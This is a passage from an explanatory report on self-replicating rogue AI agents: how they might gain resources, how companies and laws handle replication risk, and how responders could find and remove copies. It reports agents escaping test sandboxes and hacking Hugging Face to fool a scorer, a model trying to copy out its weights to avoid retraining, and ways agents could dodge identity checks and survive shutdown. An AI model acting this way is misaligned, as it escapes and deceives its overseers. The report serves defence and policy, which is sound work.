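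Legal ownership may also mean little if the owners can't understand or direct what they own. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems could effectively own themselves, and Smith still worries that AI might successfully demand ownership of its means of production. Alexander gives an example that would need no change in the law. If a government banned a ride-hailing company, an automated service could replace it, taking payment in cryptocurrency and using some of its fares to pay for computing power. The service might keep running even if the government arrested the programmer.

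Property law protects people well as long as they can enforce it against automated companies and machines. This would be much harder if the police and courts relied on those companies for equipment and information.

### Fencing off trade among agents

Some researchers want to shape the machine economy early rather than try to regain control of it later. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe "sandbox economies", markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They distinguish these markets by whether people planned them and by how easily money and disruption can pass between them and the human economy. They think current trends lead towards an unplanned market closely tied to the human economy, where a crash among agents could quickly hurt people.

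They propose several ways to steer such markets. One is to give every user's agent the same starting budget in auctions for scarce resources, so that people with more money or better agents don't automatically get everything. Another is to organise markets around shared goals, such as scientific problems, and reward agents for progress towards them. They also want digital credentials that identify agents and record their behaviour.

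But isolating agents strictly enough to contain every problem would also prevent most of the benefits. Agents that can trade only play money can't buy a real medicine or sell a useful design. Even a small closed system can fail to contain its agents, as when the iLands agents emailed journalists to ask for money. In a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) treat the institutions such markets will need as an open question.

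Korinek's proposals focus on resources rather than trade. Governments could guarantee everyone a subsistence income, reserve certain property rights for people, or steer technological progress to help people. Reserving farmland, for instance, would stop machines from outbidding people for the land that feeds them, however rich the machine economy became. This deals more directly with the danger in Epoch AI's model and the production web story, where people suffer from losing access to scarce resources. It would still depend on a government able to enforce the reservation.

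### Rogue agents or lawful ones

An economy without people could arise without rogue agents. In Critch's story, ordinary companies build it while competing for customers, and the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe requires no secret plan or coordinated grab for power. Lawful companies are also better placed to build it, because they can openly buy land, get permits and order specialised equipment. A rogue population that had to avoid attention would struggle to build a chip plant.

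Rogue agents could still benefit from what lawful companies had built. Korinek notes that machines can obtain resources by trading within the system of property rights or by taking them outside it, as computer viruses do. If companies had already automated the mines, power stations and chip plants, rogue agents would only need to buy from them or take control of them. Lawful competition could therefore automate physical production, the last and hardest condition of the full scenario, before any agent escaped.

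Moravec expected that an accident or human malice would occasionally produce a rogue robot or company even in a well-regulated machine economy. He wanted every automated company to have a built-in duty to join the others in acting against outlaws, by refusing them services or, if necessary, by force. An outlaw that depended on other companies for power, chips and repairs would then be vulnerable, as long as those companies could recognise it and still obeyed the rules.

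## Preventing a system from getting loose

Prevention depends first on the people who train and test a model, then on whoever decides how to release it, and finally on the companies that sell computing power or move money. The early stages matter most because, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out, a spreading agent has no single off switch.

### Training a model not to spread

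A developer can train a model to refuse instructions to copy itself. Pan and colleagues suspected that the two models in their first study lacked this training, since neither refused in any trial.

Refusals are a weak barrier. In Palisade's experiment, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first target, in none of 114 runs against the second, and in 78% of runs against the third. A model that refused to set up software on any new machine would also refuse a lot of legitimate work, such as adding a second server for a company, so the developer has to teach it to check whether the owner has agreed.

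Training can also change a model's inclinations. In an experiment cited by Palisade, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control. Developers can look for such effects, and for accidental rewards like those OpenAI found for probing its systems. This takes researchers' time, and fixing a problem may mean repeating expensive training.

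### Keeping tests contained

Stricter rules about release would not have prevented July's attack on Hugging Face, which came out of a test of a mostly unreleased model.

Developers can cut test machines off from the internet, limit how long agents run and monitor what they do, but these measures make testing slower or less realistic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sandboxing and model-weight security among the company's ways of blocking harmful actions. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, but says that if they did, catastrophic harm would be only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

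Protecting the weights is the most direct way to prevent a full escape, and their size helps. The stronger protections Anthropic announced in May 2025 included limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. At 100 megabits per second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take almost two days, which gives staff time to notice. The limit protects small or compressed models less because they can be copied faster.

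A person could also steal the weights and launch the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, records that the company's main security standard has not covered sophisticated insiders since May 2025. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the threats behind the standard mostly didn't depend on theft. That reasoning may be right for the weapons risks Anthropic had in mind, but a single stolen copy could start a self-replicating population.

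Complete protection isn't yet possible. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of the policy, cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible".

Outsiders can also check a company's precautions before anything goes wrong. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedding evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. Such evaluators could examine models that the public never sees, but the company has to trust them with its secrets.

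### How replication lost its place in company frameworks

Several AI companies have published frameworks that specify which model abilities should trigger stronger safeguards. Replication used to feature prominently in them.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, made early signs of autonomous replication a trigger for "ASL-3", stricter rules on security and use. According to a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a later evaluation set its warning line at 50% success on five tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

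In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded the trigger to a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but not automatically to stronger safeguards. According to the policy's changelog, the company had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but had since concluded that replication abilities "at the levels we initially considered" did not require ASL-3. The same revision added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

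A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the ability to self-replicate was already concerning, and asked why Anthropic had replaced it with a much riskier ability. The commenter also accused the company of abandoning tests specified in advance, but withdrew the accusation after another reader pointed out that the old policy hadn't required them either. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticizes the new policy more narrowly, for mentioning only security when the old one aimed at "containment", which covered a model copying itself out as well as people stealing it.

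The February 2026 rewrite dropped replication from the thresholds altogether. Anthropic gave general reasons for the rewrite but none specific to replication:

- Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold.
- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone.

The version in force since July 2026 has thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. The misalignment threshold mainly concerns sabotage by systems that people rely on heavily, such as those inside AI companies. It doesn't obviously cover an agent that rents a server and earns the money to pay for it.

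The research threshold may restore some of the lost protection. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations of future models rather than its observations of current ones. At this threshold, the policy recommends that developers across the industry protect their weights even against well-resourced attackers. In its own plan, Anthropic promises ambitious security research and AI-assisted monitoring of all critical development work, but doesn't guarantee that level of security.

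OpenAI originally tracked replication as part of a category called "Model Autonomy". In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split that category up. Self-improvement stayed among the tracked categories, which can delay a release, while autonomous replication and adaptation became a research category, which can't. To be tracked, a risk must meet five criteria:

1. There is a plausible route to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
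2. Tests can measure the relevant ability.
3. The harm could be that severe.
4. The harm would be new, in that nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the research categories do not yet meet these criteria. The framework adds that the threat models for replication (detailed accounts of how it would cause harm) were not mature enough.

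OpenAI's definition of replication also excludes abilities that the company tracks in other categories. An agent that spread by breaking into computers would therefore fall mostly under cybersecurity, which OpenAI still tracks. No tracked category would specifically cover an agent that rented its servers with money from fraud.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is doomed to fail, especially against autonomous systems. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more positive about the framework's research categories, but raises the concern that models might undermine safeguards without anyone noticing.

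Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a critical capability level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version replaced this with levels for automating AI research and for reasoning that could help a model undermine human control. The September 2025 version also addressed models that might stop their operators from directing or shutting them down. The later versions would cover a model that copied itself to avoid shutdown, but they are less suited to one that copies itself because a customer asked it to.

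The companies' case was reasonable at first, because the models of 2024 could not do much harm by replicating, and a threshold that triggers expensive measures too early takes effort away from other risks. But Anthropic's explanation applied only to the levels it first considered. That suggests raising the threshold, but Anthropic's policy no longer has one. OpenAI's criteria also fit replication better than they did in April 2025. Palisade and others have since measured replication from start to finish, and a population that nobody can switch off comes close to harm that is impossible to remedy.

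One compromise would be to treat replication much as OpenAI treats another research category, the ability to undermine safeguards. If a model has that ability and also has dangerous abilities in a tracked category, OpenAI requires evidence that the safeguards will still work. A similar rule would suit replication because its main danger is that it makes other failures harder to undo.

### Choosing how to release a model

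A developer can keep a finished model to itself, sell access to it, or publish the weights. Keeping it private costs the most revenue, and competitors may release something similar anyway. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could catch up.

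Anthropic's policy does not generally require such a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company now presents some of its former promises as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is a real problem for any company acting alone, but it also gives every company a reason to wait for the others. Anthropic does commit to delaying if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors can all make a strong case that their own models are safe.

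Selling access is reversible. If a customer's agents start spreading, the developer can close the account, change the model or withdraw it. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up all three options. Suppose people have downloaded a model 100,000 times when its developer discovers a serious flaw and asks everyone to delete it. If people delete 99.9% of the copies, 100 remain, and anyone who has one can share it again. Releasing a corrected version doesn't change the old files, and a licence that forbids misuse won't stop someone who is planning a crime.

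Anyone with the weights can train away the model's refusals, so the developer has to decide before publishing the weights whether the model would still be acceptable without its refusals.

Publishing a model's weights has large benefits. Researchers can study the model, businesses can run it without sending their data to anyone, and defenders can use it for tasks a hosted model would refuse. A developer that withholds its weights gives these up, and people who want to misuse a model can still use the ones that are already public.

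A partial remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that removing material on cyberattacks reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored only 33%, so the new one was still much better at hacking.

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data may be a longer-lasting safeguard than training the model to refuse requests. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out biological-weapons material. The model resisted substantial later attempts to teach it the material, but it could still use such information when someone supplied it. This seriously limits the method for agents, which can look things up while they work, as Guan and colleagues' worm did.

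Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, twelve days after the release. A gap like this is an easy precaution that gives the company time to withdraw the model. A longer gap would give outsiders more time to find problems, but would also give competitors more time to catch up.

### Promises and red lines

The strongest international language on replication is not binding. At an International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The signatories, who included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed as individuals and could not commit any government. A ban on the ability to self-replicate would also be very strict now, since ordinary open-weight models have that ability.

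Governments took a softer position at the Seoul summit that May. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union named autonomous replication without human permission as a possible source of severe risk, and agreed to work on thresholds for such risks. China did not sign. Separately, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Zhipu (now Z.ai), the maker of GLM-5.2.

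Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can fine a company that ignores them. Anthropic's current policy treats its strictest safety standards as recommendations that it can't promise to follow alone, which is hard to reconcile with those commitments.

The White House obtained another set of voluntary promises in September 2026, when six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

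### Binding law in Europe and California

The EU AI Act, the broadest binding law, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Its introductory text lists models that copy themselves among the risks to consider. Open-weight models in this group must meet the same requirements.

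A code of practice from July 2025 describes how developers can comply with the law. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies. The code covers loss of control and lists self-replication as one possible cause. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

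California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Each company decides what its framework requires, including how much weight to give replication. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for the largest companies.

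To comply with both laws, OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than in the *Preparedness Framework*. It describes three tiers for loss of control. None mentions replication, but an example in the highest tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity "against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. The laws have thus led OpenAI to cover some of the missing risk again, but only at a level where the model already outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects.

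SB 53's reporting rules have a gap when a warning would be most useful, before an escaped model has hurt anyone. The law generally treats the theft of weights, or the loss of control over a model, as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. If a model copied itself to a rented server without hurting anyone, its developer would have to report this if the model had deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, the developer might have no duty to report until the copy had done serious damage.

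### Does the EU law reach a test that goes wrong?

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked them how they contain and test their models.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web. Their argument is strongest for the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the agents, if that model was already on sale in Europe.

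The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents attacked real servers, but OpenAI had meant to keep them in a sandbox. The lawmakers were probably thinking of deliberate trials outside a laboratory, so it isn't clear that an accidental breakout counts as real-world testing.

If the exemption covers these tests, the most dangerous stage of development could be the least regulated. But under a narrow reading, universities and small companies might have to meet the requirements for finished products while still experimenting. A better rule might exempt tests from most requirements but always require containment, monitoring and prompt reporting of a breakout.

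### What Congress might add

The United States has no comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference | Would it have applied to the July test? |
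|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Only if the regulator could act on unreleased models |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release | Probably not through the approval rule, which applies only before a release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for unintended actions against third parties | Yes, evaluators could have inspected the test and Hugging Face could have sought damages |

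The SAFE AI Act fits the known incidents best, because it covers what happens inside a company before release. Liability would also give developers a financial reason to contain their agents, even where the regulator had no specific rule. But the Act has only one Republican backer so far, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Amodei also wants a federal law with embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

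None of these measures could recall weights that are already public. A national law also has little power over a foreign developer that doesn't sell in that country, even though anyone there can download its model. Agreement with China therefore matters more than it would for a product that customs officers could stop at a border.

### Checking who rents the computers

Once a capable model is public, the next place to control it is the hardware it runs on. Cloud companies could check their customers' identities, as banks do. An agent without an owner would then have to forge an identity or persuade a person to lend one. The checks would cause delays for honest customers and reduce their privacy, and small cloud companies might struggle to afford them.

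In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a limited version of this, which would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models with potential for malicious hacking. The proposal had not become a rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI provisions. The EU AI Act regulates the developers and users of AI, but doesn't require cloud companies to identify everyone who rents their processors.

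Even if it had taken effect, the proposal would have missed much of this scenario. The AI reporting rule covered training, whereas a copied agent only needs to run a finished model. An agent could also claim to be an American customer, and the checks would then depend on how well the company tested that claim.

Checking only big spenders would be cheaper, but copies of a small model could easily avoid the check. Palisade puts the rent for a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1–2 an hour, or $720–1,440 for 30 days. If cloud companies checked only customers who spent more than $10,000 a month, at least six copies could share one account without being checked. Larger models would reach the limit with fewer copies. The two-GPU machine for Qwen3.5-122B costs $5–8 an hour, so two copies running for a month could exceed it.

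Identity checks don't stop an agent from using hijacked machines, because the real owners have already passed them. They also fail if a person knowingly rents servers for an agent, or if a reseller accepts customers without verifying who they are. Still, the checks would make growth slower and more expensive for agents that rent servers, especially if each new account needed another convincing identity.

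Many countries require cryptocurrency exchanges to identify their customers, much as banks do. But an agent doesn't need an exchange if a cloud company accepts cryptocurrency directly, so these checks work best when cloud companies also identify their customers.

### Giving agents an identity

An agent could also carry its own identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual running instances of an AI system, linked to information such as its safety record. The bicycle shop's agent might show a supplier a digitally signed credential that names the shop as its operator. If the agent started placing thousands of absurd orders, the supplier would know whom to call, and other companies could refuse that instance without blocking every agent built on the same model.

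Existing law mostly concerns whether people know they are dealing with a machine. The EU AI Act generally requires AI systems that interact with people to disclose that they are AI, and a California law in force since 2019 forbids using undisclosed bots to mislead people in order to sell something or influence a vote. Neither law requires a unique identifier that can be traced to an operator.

A rogue agent would omit its identifier or pretend to be a person. Identifiers therefore help against such agents only if websites and cloud companies turn away visitors who have none. But people would then need to prove they are human, which would end much of the anonymity that dissidents, whistleblowers and ordinary users rely on. A reasonable compromise is to require proof only for actions that help an agent spread, such as renting a powerful server, and leave reading and ordinary conversation open.

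A stolen identifier would be harder to deal with. If an agent took over the bicycle shop's laptop, it could use the shop's credential, and suppliers would see a customer they already trusted. Tracing the credential would wrongly implicate the shop, but it would still lead to the infected laptop.

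## Finding and shutting down a spreading system

Tracing one copy of an agent to an infected laptop leaves the other copies running. To stop the whole population, responders would have to notice the outbreak, identify what is being copied and what the copies depend on, cut that off, remove the copies and check for any that remain. Different organisations hold the information and the power at each step.

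| Step | Who holds the information or the power | Sign that the step has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the outbreak | Machine owners, cloud companies, network operators, model providers | A victim reports it before the company whose model is involved |
| Establish what is being copied | Whoever has an infected machine; the model's developer | Responders close the agents' accounts and the copies keep working |
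| Find what the copies depend on | Cloud companies, payment companies, network operators; police, who can demand records | New copies turn up that no known account or supplier explains |
| Cut it off | Model providers, cloud companies, payment companies, network operators | Activity falls at one company and rises at another |
| Remove the copies | Machine owners; cloud companies on their own servers; police with a court order | The number of infected machines stops falling |
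| Check for survivors | Network operators, cloud companies, security companies | Copies reappear after responders lift the blocks |

### From the first sign to a diagnosis

The first evidence would probably be scattered. A machine's owner might notice a processor running at full load overnight, while a cloud company might notice a new customer renting unusually many servers. A model provider can examine the requests that agents send to its models, but agents running their own weights send it none. Even the company best placed to notice can be slow. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its servers in July. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not investigate until an internal alert three days later.

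A delay matters more when the population is growing faster. A ten-day delay leaves responders with about 1.6 times as many copies to find if the population doubles every 14 days, and about a thousand times as many if it doubles every day.

A company that notices signs of a spreading system may not know whether to treat them as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. Without these, a cloud company that found thirty unexplained copies of an AI agent might spend days deciding whom to tell. The report recommends that developers set escalation rules in advance and practise them, and that governments consider making incident reporting mandatory.

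Responders then need to capture a copy and find out what kind of system it is, because that determines whom they should contact. If it is a harness, they should contact the model provider. If it is a full set of weights, they should contact the owners of the machines it runs on. If it is only a persona, they should contact the owners of the agents that adopted the text.

Responders may also need to know who started the outbreak. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants, including current and former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

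Before the players knew whether China or a rogue agent had launched the attack, they favoured incompatible responses. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan, but if a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They therefore looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

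The players also wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly. Many noted that most of the necessary experts work for private companies, so the government might need to make an arrangement with AI developers before a crisis. It would also need information from the owners of the affected networks, since it can't see most of what happens on them.

### Cutting off what the copies need

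*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an out-of-control system might depend on: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies. Today's agents need only processors, electricity and a network connection, though some also need money or an account with a model provider.

Each supplier sees only part of the population. A payment company may be able to link one rented server to others that the same customer paid for, and a network operator may see which machines communicate with a known copy. Police can demand records that companies would not hand over voluntarily, but requests to another country can take months.

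Two independent searches would let responders estimate how many copies they have missed. Suppose cloud companies find 400 copies, network operators find 300, and 240 copies appear on both lists. The network operators found 60% of the copies on the cloud companies' list. If they also found 60% of the whole population, there are 500 copies. The two lists together contain 460 different copies, so about 40 are still missing. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same machines.

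The suppliers should then act at the same time, because staggered bans give agents time to change suppliers. Gruetzemacher sorts possible measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 measures stay within one data centre, such as isolating a group of machines. Class 1 measures include closing whole cloud regions or parts of the network. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power, which could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

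Gruetzemacher also distinguishes between deliberate and accidental loss of control. Authorities would respond to a system that actively resists by escalating step by step, keeping each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was over. Accidents, such as agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow, call for automatic circuit-breakers like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. These are politically easier to introduce. However, responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to fool a scorer, but from the outside they looked like any other intruder.

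False alarms limit how much an automatic breaker should do. If a cloud company has a million customers and its alarm wrongly flags one in 10,000 each day, the breaker will pause 100 innocent customers daily. That may be tolerable if the pause lasts ten minutes and a person can reverse it, but an alarm with the same error rate should not be able to shut down a region's network.

Cutting off a population's supplies may leave inactive copies on disks and in backups. Gruetzemacher warns that if responders restore services before dealing with these copies, the danger may become nearly as great as before. One proposal is to restart machines in a restricted "safe mode" while technicians check them. Replacing the affected equipment or leaving it disconnected is the most reliable method, but it would be enormously expensive after a large outbreak.

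### Conficker's author lost control, but the worm survived

The Conficker worm, which appeared in late 2008, shows how different containment and removal can be. It infected Windows computers and connected them into a botnet, a network of machines an attacker can control remotely. Microsoft, other companies and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, formed the Conficker Working Group to fight it.

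Infected machines checked a changing list of web addresses for new instructions. The group worked out the list in advance and registered or blocked the addresses before the worm's author could use them. This became much harder when a new version used addresses under 103 country domains, such as India's .in and France's .fr. SecurityWeek reports that the organisations running these domains generally had no formal relationship with ICANN, and that local laws sometimes made blocking difficult. ICANN's own review (2010) describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year.

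According to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the group considered its biggest success to be keeping Conficker's author from gaining control of the botnet, and its biggest failure to be not getting the infected computers cleaned. These judgements come from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security.

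| Date | Estimated number of infected machines |
|---|---|
| January 2009 | 9–15 million |
| When the group cut off the botnet's control system | 6.5 million |
| End of 2011 | 1.7 million |
| Mid-2015 | 400,000 |
| 2019 | 500,000 |

The figures for the cut-off and for 2011 come from Dark Reading (2012), which reported that Conficker was still spreading, mainly through weak or stolen passwords. The estimates in the table use different methods, so the apparent rise after 2015 may not be real. If the estimates are accurate, infections halved about every 20 months between the end of 2011 and mid-2015. The worm lasted more than a decade, although nobody was directing or improving it.

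Helping the owners of infected machines did not obviously get the machines cleaned faster. Elektor's *Abandoned Zombies Haunt the Net* describes a study of six years of clean-up by Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten, with special attention to national anti-botnet centres. The researchers found that these centres had made no visible difference and that nearly a million machines were still infected, more than twice the table's estimate for mid-2015. Some internet providers may have decided that a worm without a controller was not worth contacting customers about.

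### Police removed Emotet, and criminals rebuilt it

In the operation against Emotet, police could remove the program from infected computers as well as block its controllers. Emotet spread mainly through malicious email attachments, and its operators sold access to infected machines to other criminals. The US Department of Justice counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021.

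In January 2021, authorities from eight countries, coordinated by the European agencies Europol and Eurojust, took control of the Emotet botnet's servers, which numbered several hundred worldwide. Infected machines then contacted servers run by the police. German police used this connection to send an update that uninstalled Emotet on 25 April.

This avoided having to wait for each owner to act, as had happened with Conficker. It also raised a legal question about how far police may go in changing software on private computers, including those in other countries. A mistake in an update sent to a million machines could do a lot of damage, which is a good reason to test updates carefully even during an outbreak.

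Emotet returned in November 2021, less than ten months after the takeover. Criminals began distributing a new version through machines already infected with another program. The police had removed the existing copies, but people who could rebuild the botnet were still free and had a reason to. Anyone who had kept an open-weight agent's weights and harness could similarly launch it again.

### Which lessons fail for software that adapts

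Both operations benefited from fixed behaviour. Conficker's code determined which addresses it would use, so defenders could work out each day's list in advance. Nobody can work out an AI agent's future choices from its weights in this way. Responders might find a useful pattern in its behaviour, but they would have to keep checking that the pattern still held.

The defenders also gained a lot by cutting the programs off from the people who controlled them. Without new instructions, Conficker could spread only by the methods its author had already built in. A rogue agent with its own weights has no controller to be cut off from, because each copy can decide what to do next. It also has no built-in reason to accept an update from the police, so the method that removed Emotet may not work.

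The lessons about organisation apply better to AI agents. The Conficker Working Group had to make arrangements with dozens of national registries during an outbreak, slow work that governments and companies could do beforehand. The Emotet operation showed that police in several countries can act together if they prepare in secret. Both cases suggest that responders should plan the clean-up from the start, rather than leave it to the owners of infected computers after the emergency.

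AI agents are easier to remove than the Conficker worm in one respect, because a large model takes up processing power that a computer's owner would miss. Conficker could run on an ordinary office computer for years without its owner noticing or caring.

### Could responders remove every copy?

Researchers disagree about whether the world could fully remove a population of rogue agents with roughly human abilities. One side thinks the agents' need for computing power makes them fairly easy to stop. Authorities may struggle to prevent every online fraud, but they should find it easier to stop the agents from spending the proceeds on servers. A larger population can do more work, but it also gives investigators more to find. And if governments could agree to slow AI development worldwide, they could presumably agree to restrict rogue agents too.

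The other side doubts that governments can police the rental of ordinary servers so tightly. Many powerful chips are already privately owned, and many companies rent them out with minimal identity checks. One participant in the debate had recently rented three servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, without any such check. Even if most countries tightened their rules, a few might not. Hacker networks and insurgent groups have often survived large efforts to eliminate them.

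Both sides accept that the world could deny rogue agents most of the chip supply, which would leave them far behind lawful companies. Those who expect some agents to survive argue only that shutting down every copy might be very hard. They do not claim that the survivors could take over, or even cause significant damage, without much greater abilities or resources.

A small share of the chip supply could still support many agents. If the world had 20 million suitable chips and rogue agents held on to one in a thousand, they would have 20,000 chips, enough for 2,500 copies that each need eight. The same chips would support far fewer copies of a very large model, which might need eight or more servers per copy.

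Conficker supports the more pessimistic view of complete removal, since responders failed to eliminate even a program that couldn't adapt. But the optimists are probably right that governments could keep the population small, as long as they kept searching for copies after their first success. Whether a small population is acceptable depends on what the remaining copies can do.

The surviving agents could also do indirect harm that a count of damaged computers would not include. One researcher who expects removal to be difficult guesses that powerful agents at large would make a serious effort to slow AI development about 20% less likely to succeed.

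### RAND's three last resorts

If ordinary measures failed and agents threatened humanity's survival, governments might consider options that would harm almost everyone. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three of them. It covers only measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice, so it leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. Vermeer thinks local measures would probably be better whenever responders can identify the targets.

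The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth to destroy the equipment that the rogue AI runs on. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden high voltages in wires and could damage electronics and power grids.

It is very uncertain whether this would work. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding would reduce it about tenfold. Many large data centres may offer similar protection, so the main targets might survive. The strongest effects would also cover a relatively small area. Vermeer roughly estimates that exposing a tenth of the world's land to them would take 150 explosions.

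The pulse would cut off people's electricity and communications, including what they needed to keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable, because the conditions for its success are extremely unlikely to all hold at once.

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. The internet has no single switch, so Vermeer considers three ways to attempt it:

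- **Stop routing traffic.** This would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States.
- **Shut down the domain name system,** which turns names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but the system exists mainly for human convenience, so an AI might not need it.
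- **Disconnect the physical network.** There are more than a thousand exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest could disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer considers a complete disconnection impossible in any useful time.

Shutting down the internet would interrupt payments, public safety services, traffic control and critical infrastructure. At best, it would contain the rogue AI, and people would then have to find and remove the copies without using the internet. The harm would grow the longer the search took.

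The third option is to send specialised AI against the rogue one. RAND discusses two versions. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto machines and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

This could be far less destructive than the other two options. The hunter would also have a clear advantage, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find resources wherever it could. But an AI with enough freedom to defeat the rogue system might itself escape control, and tight restrictions might make it too weak to win. Digital vermin would be hard to remove afterwards unless they had an off switch, which the rogue AI might discover and use.

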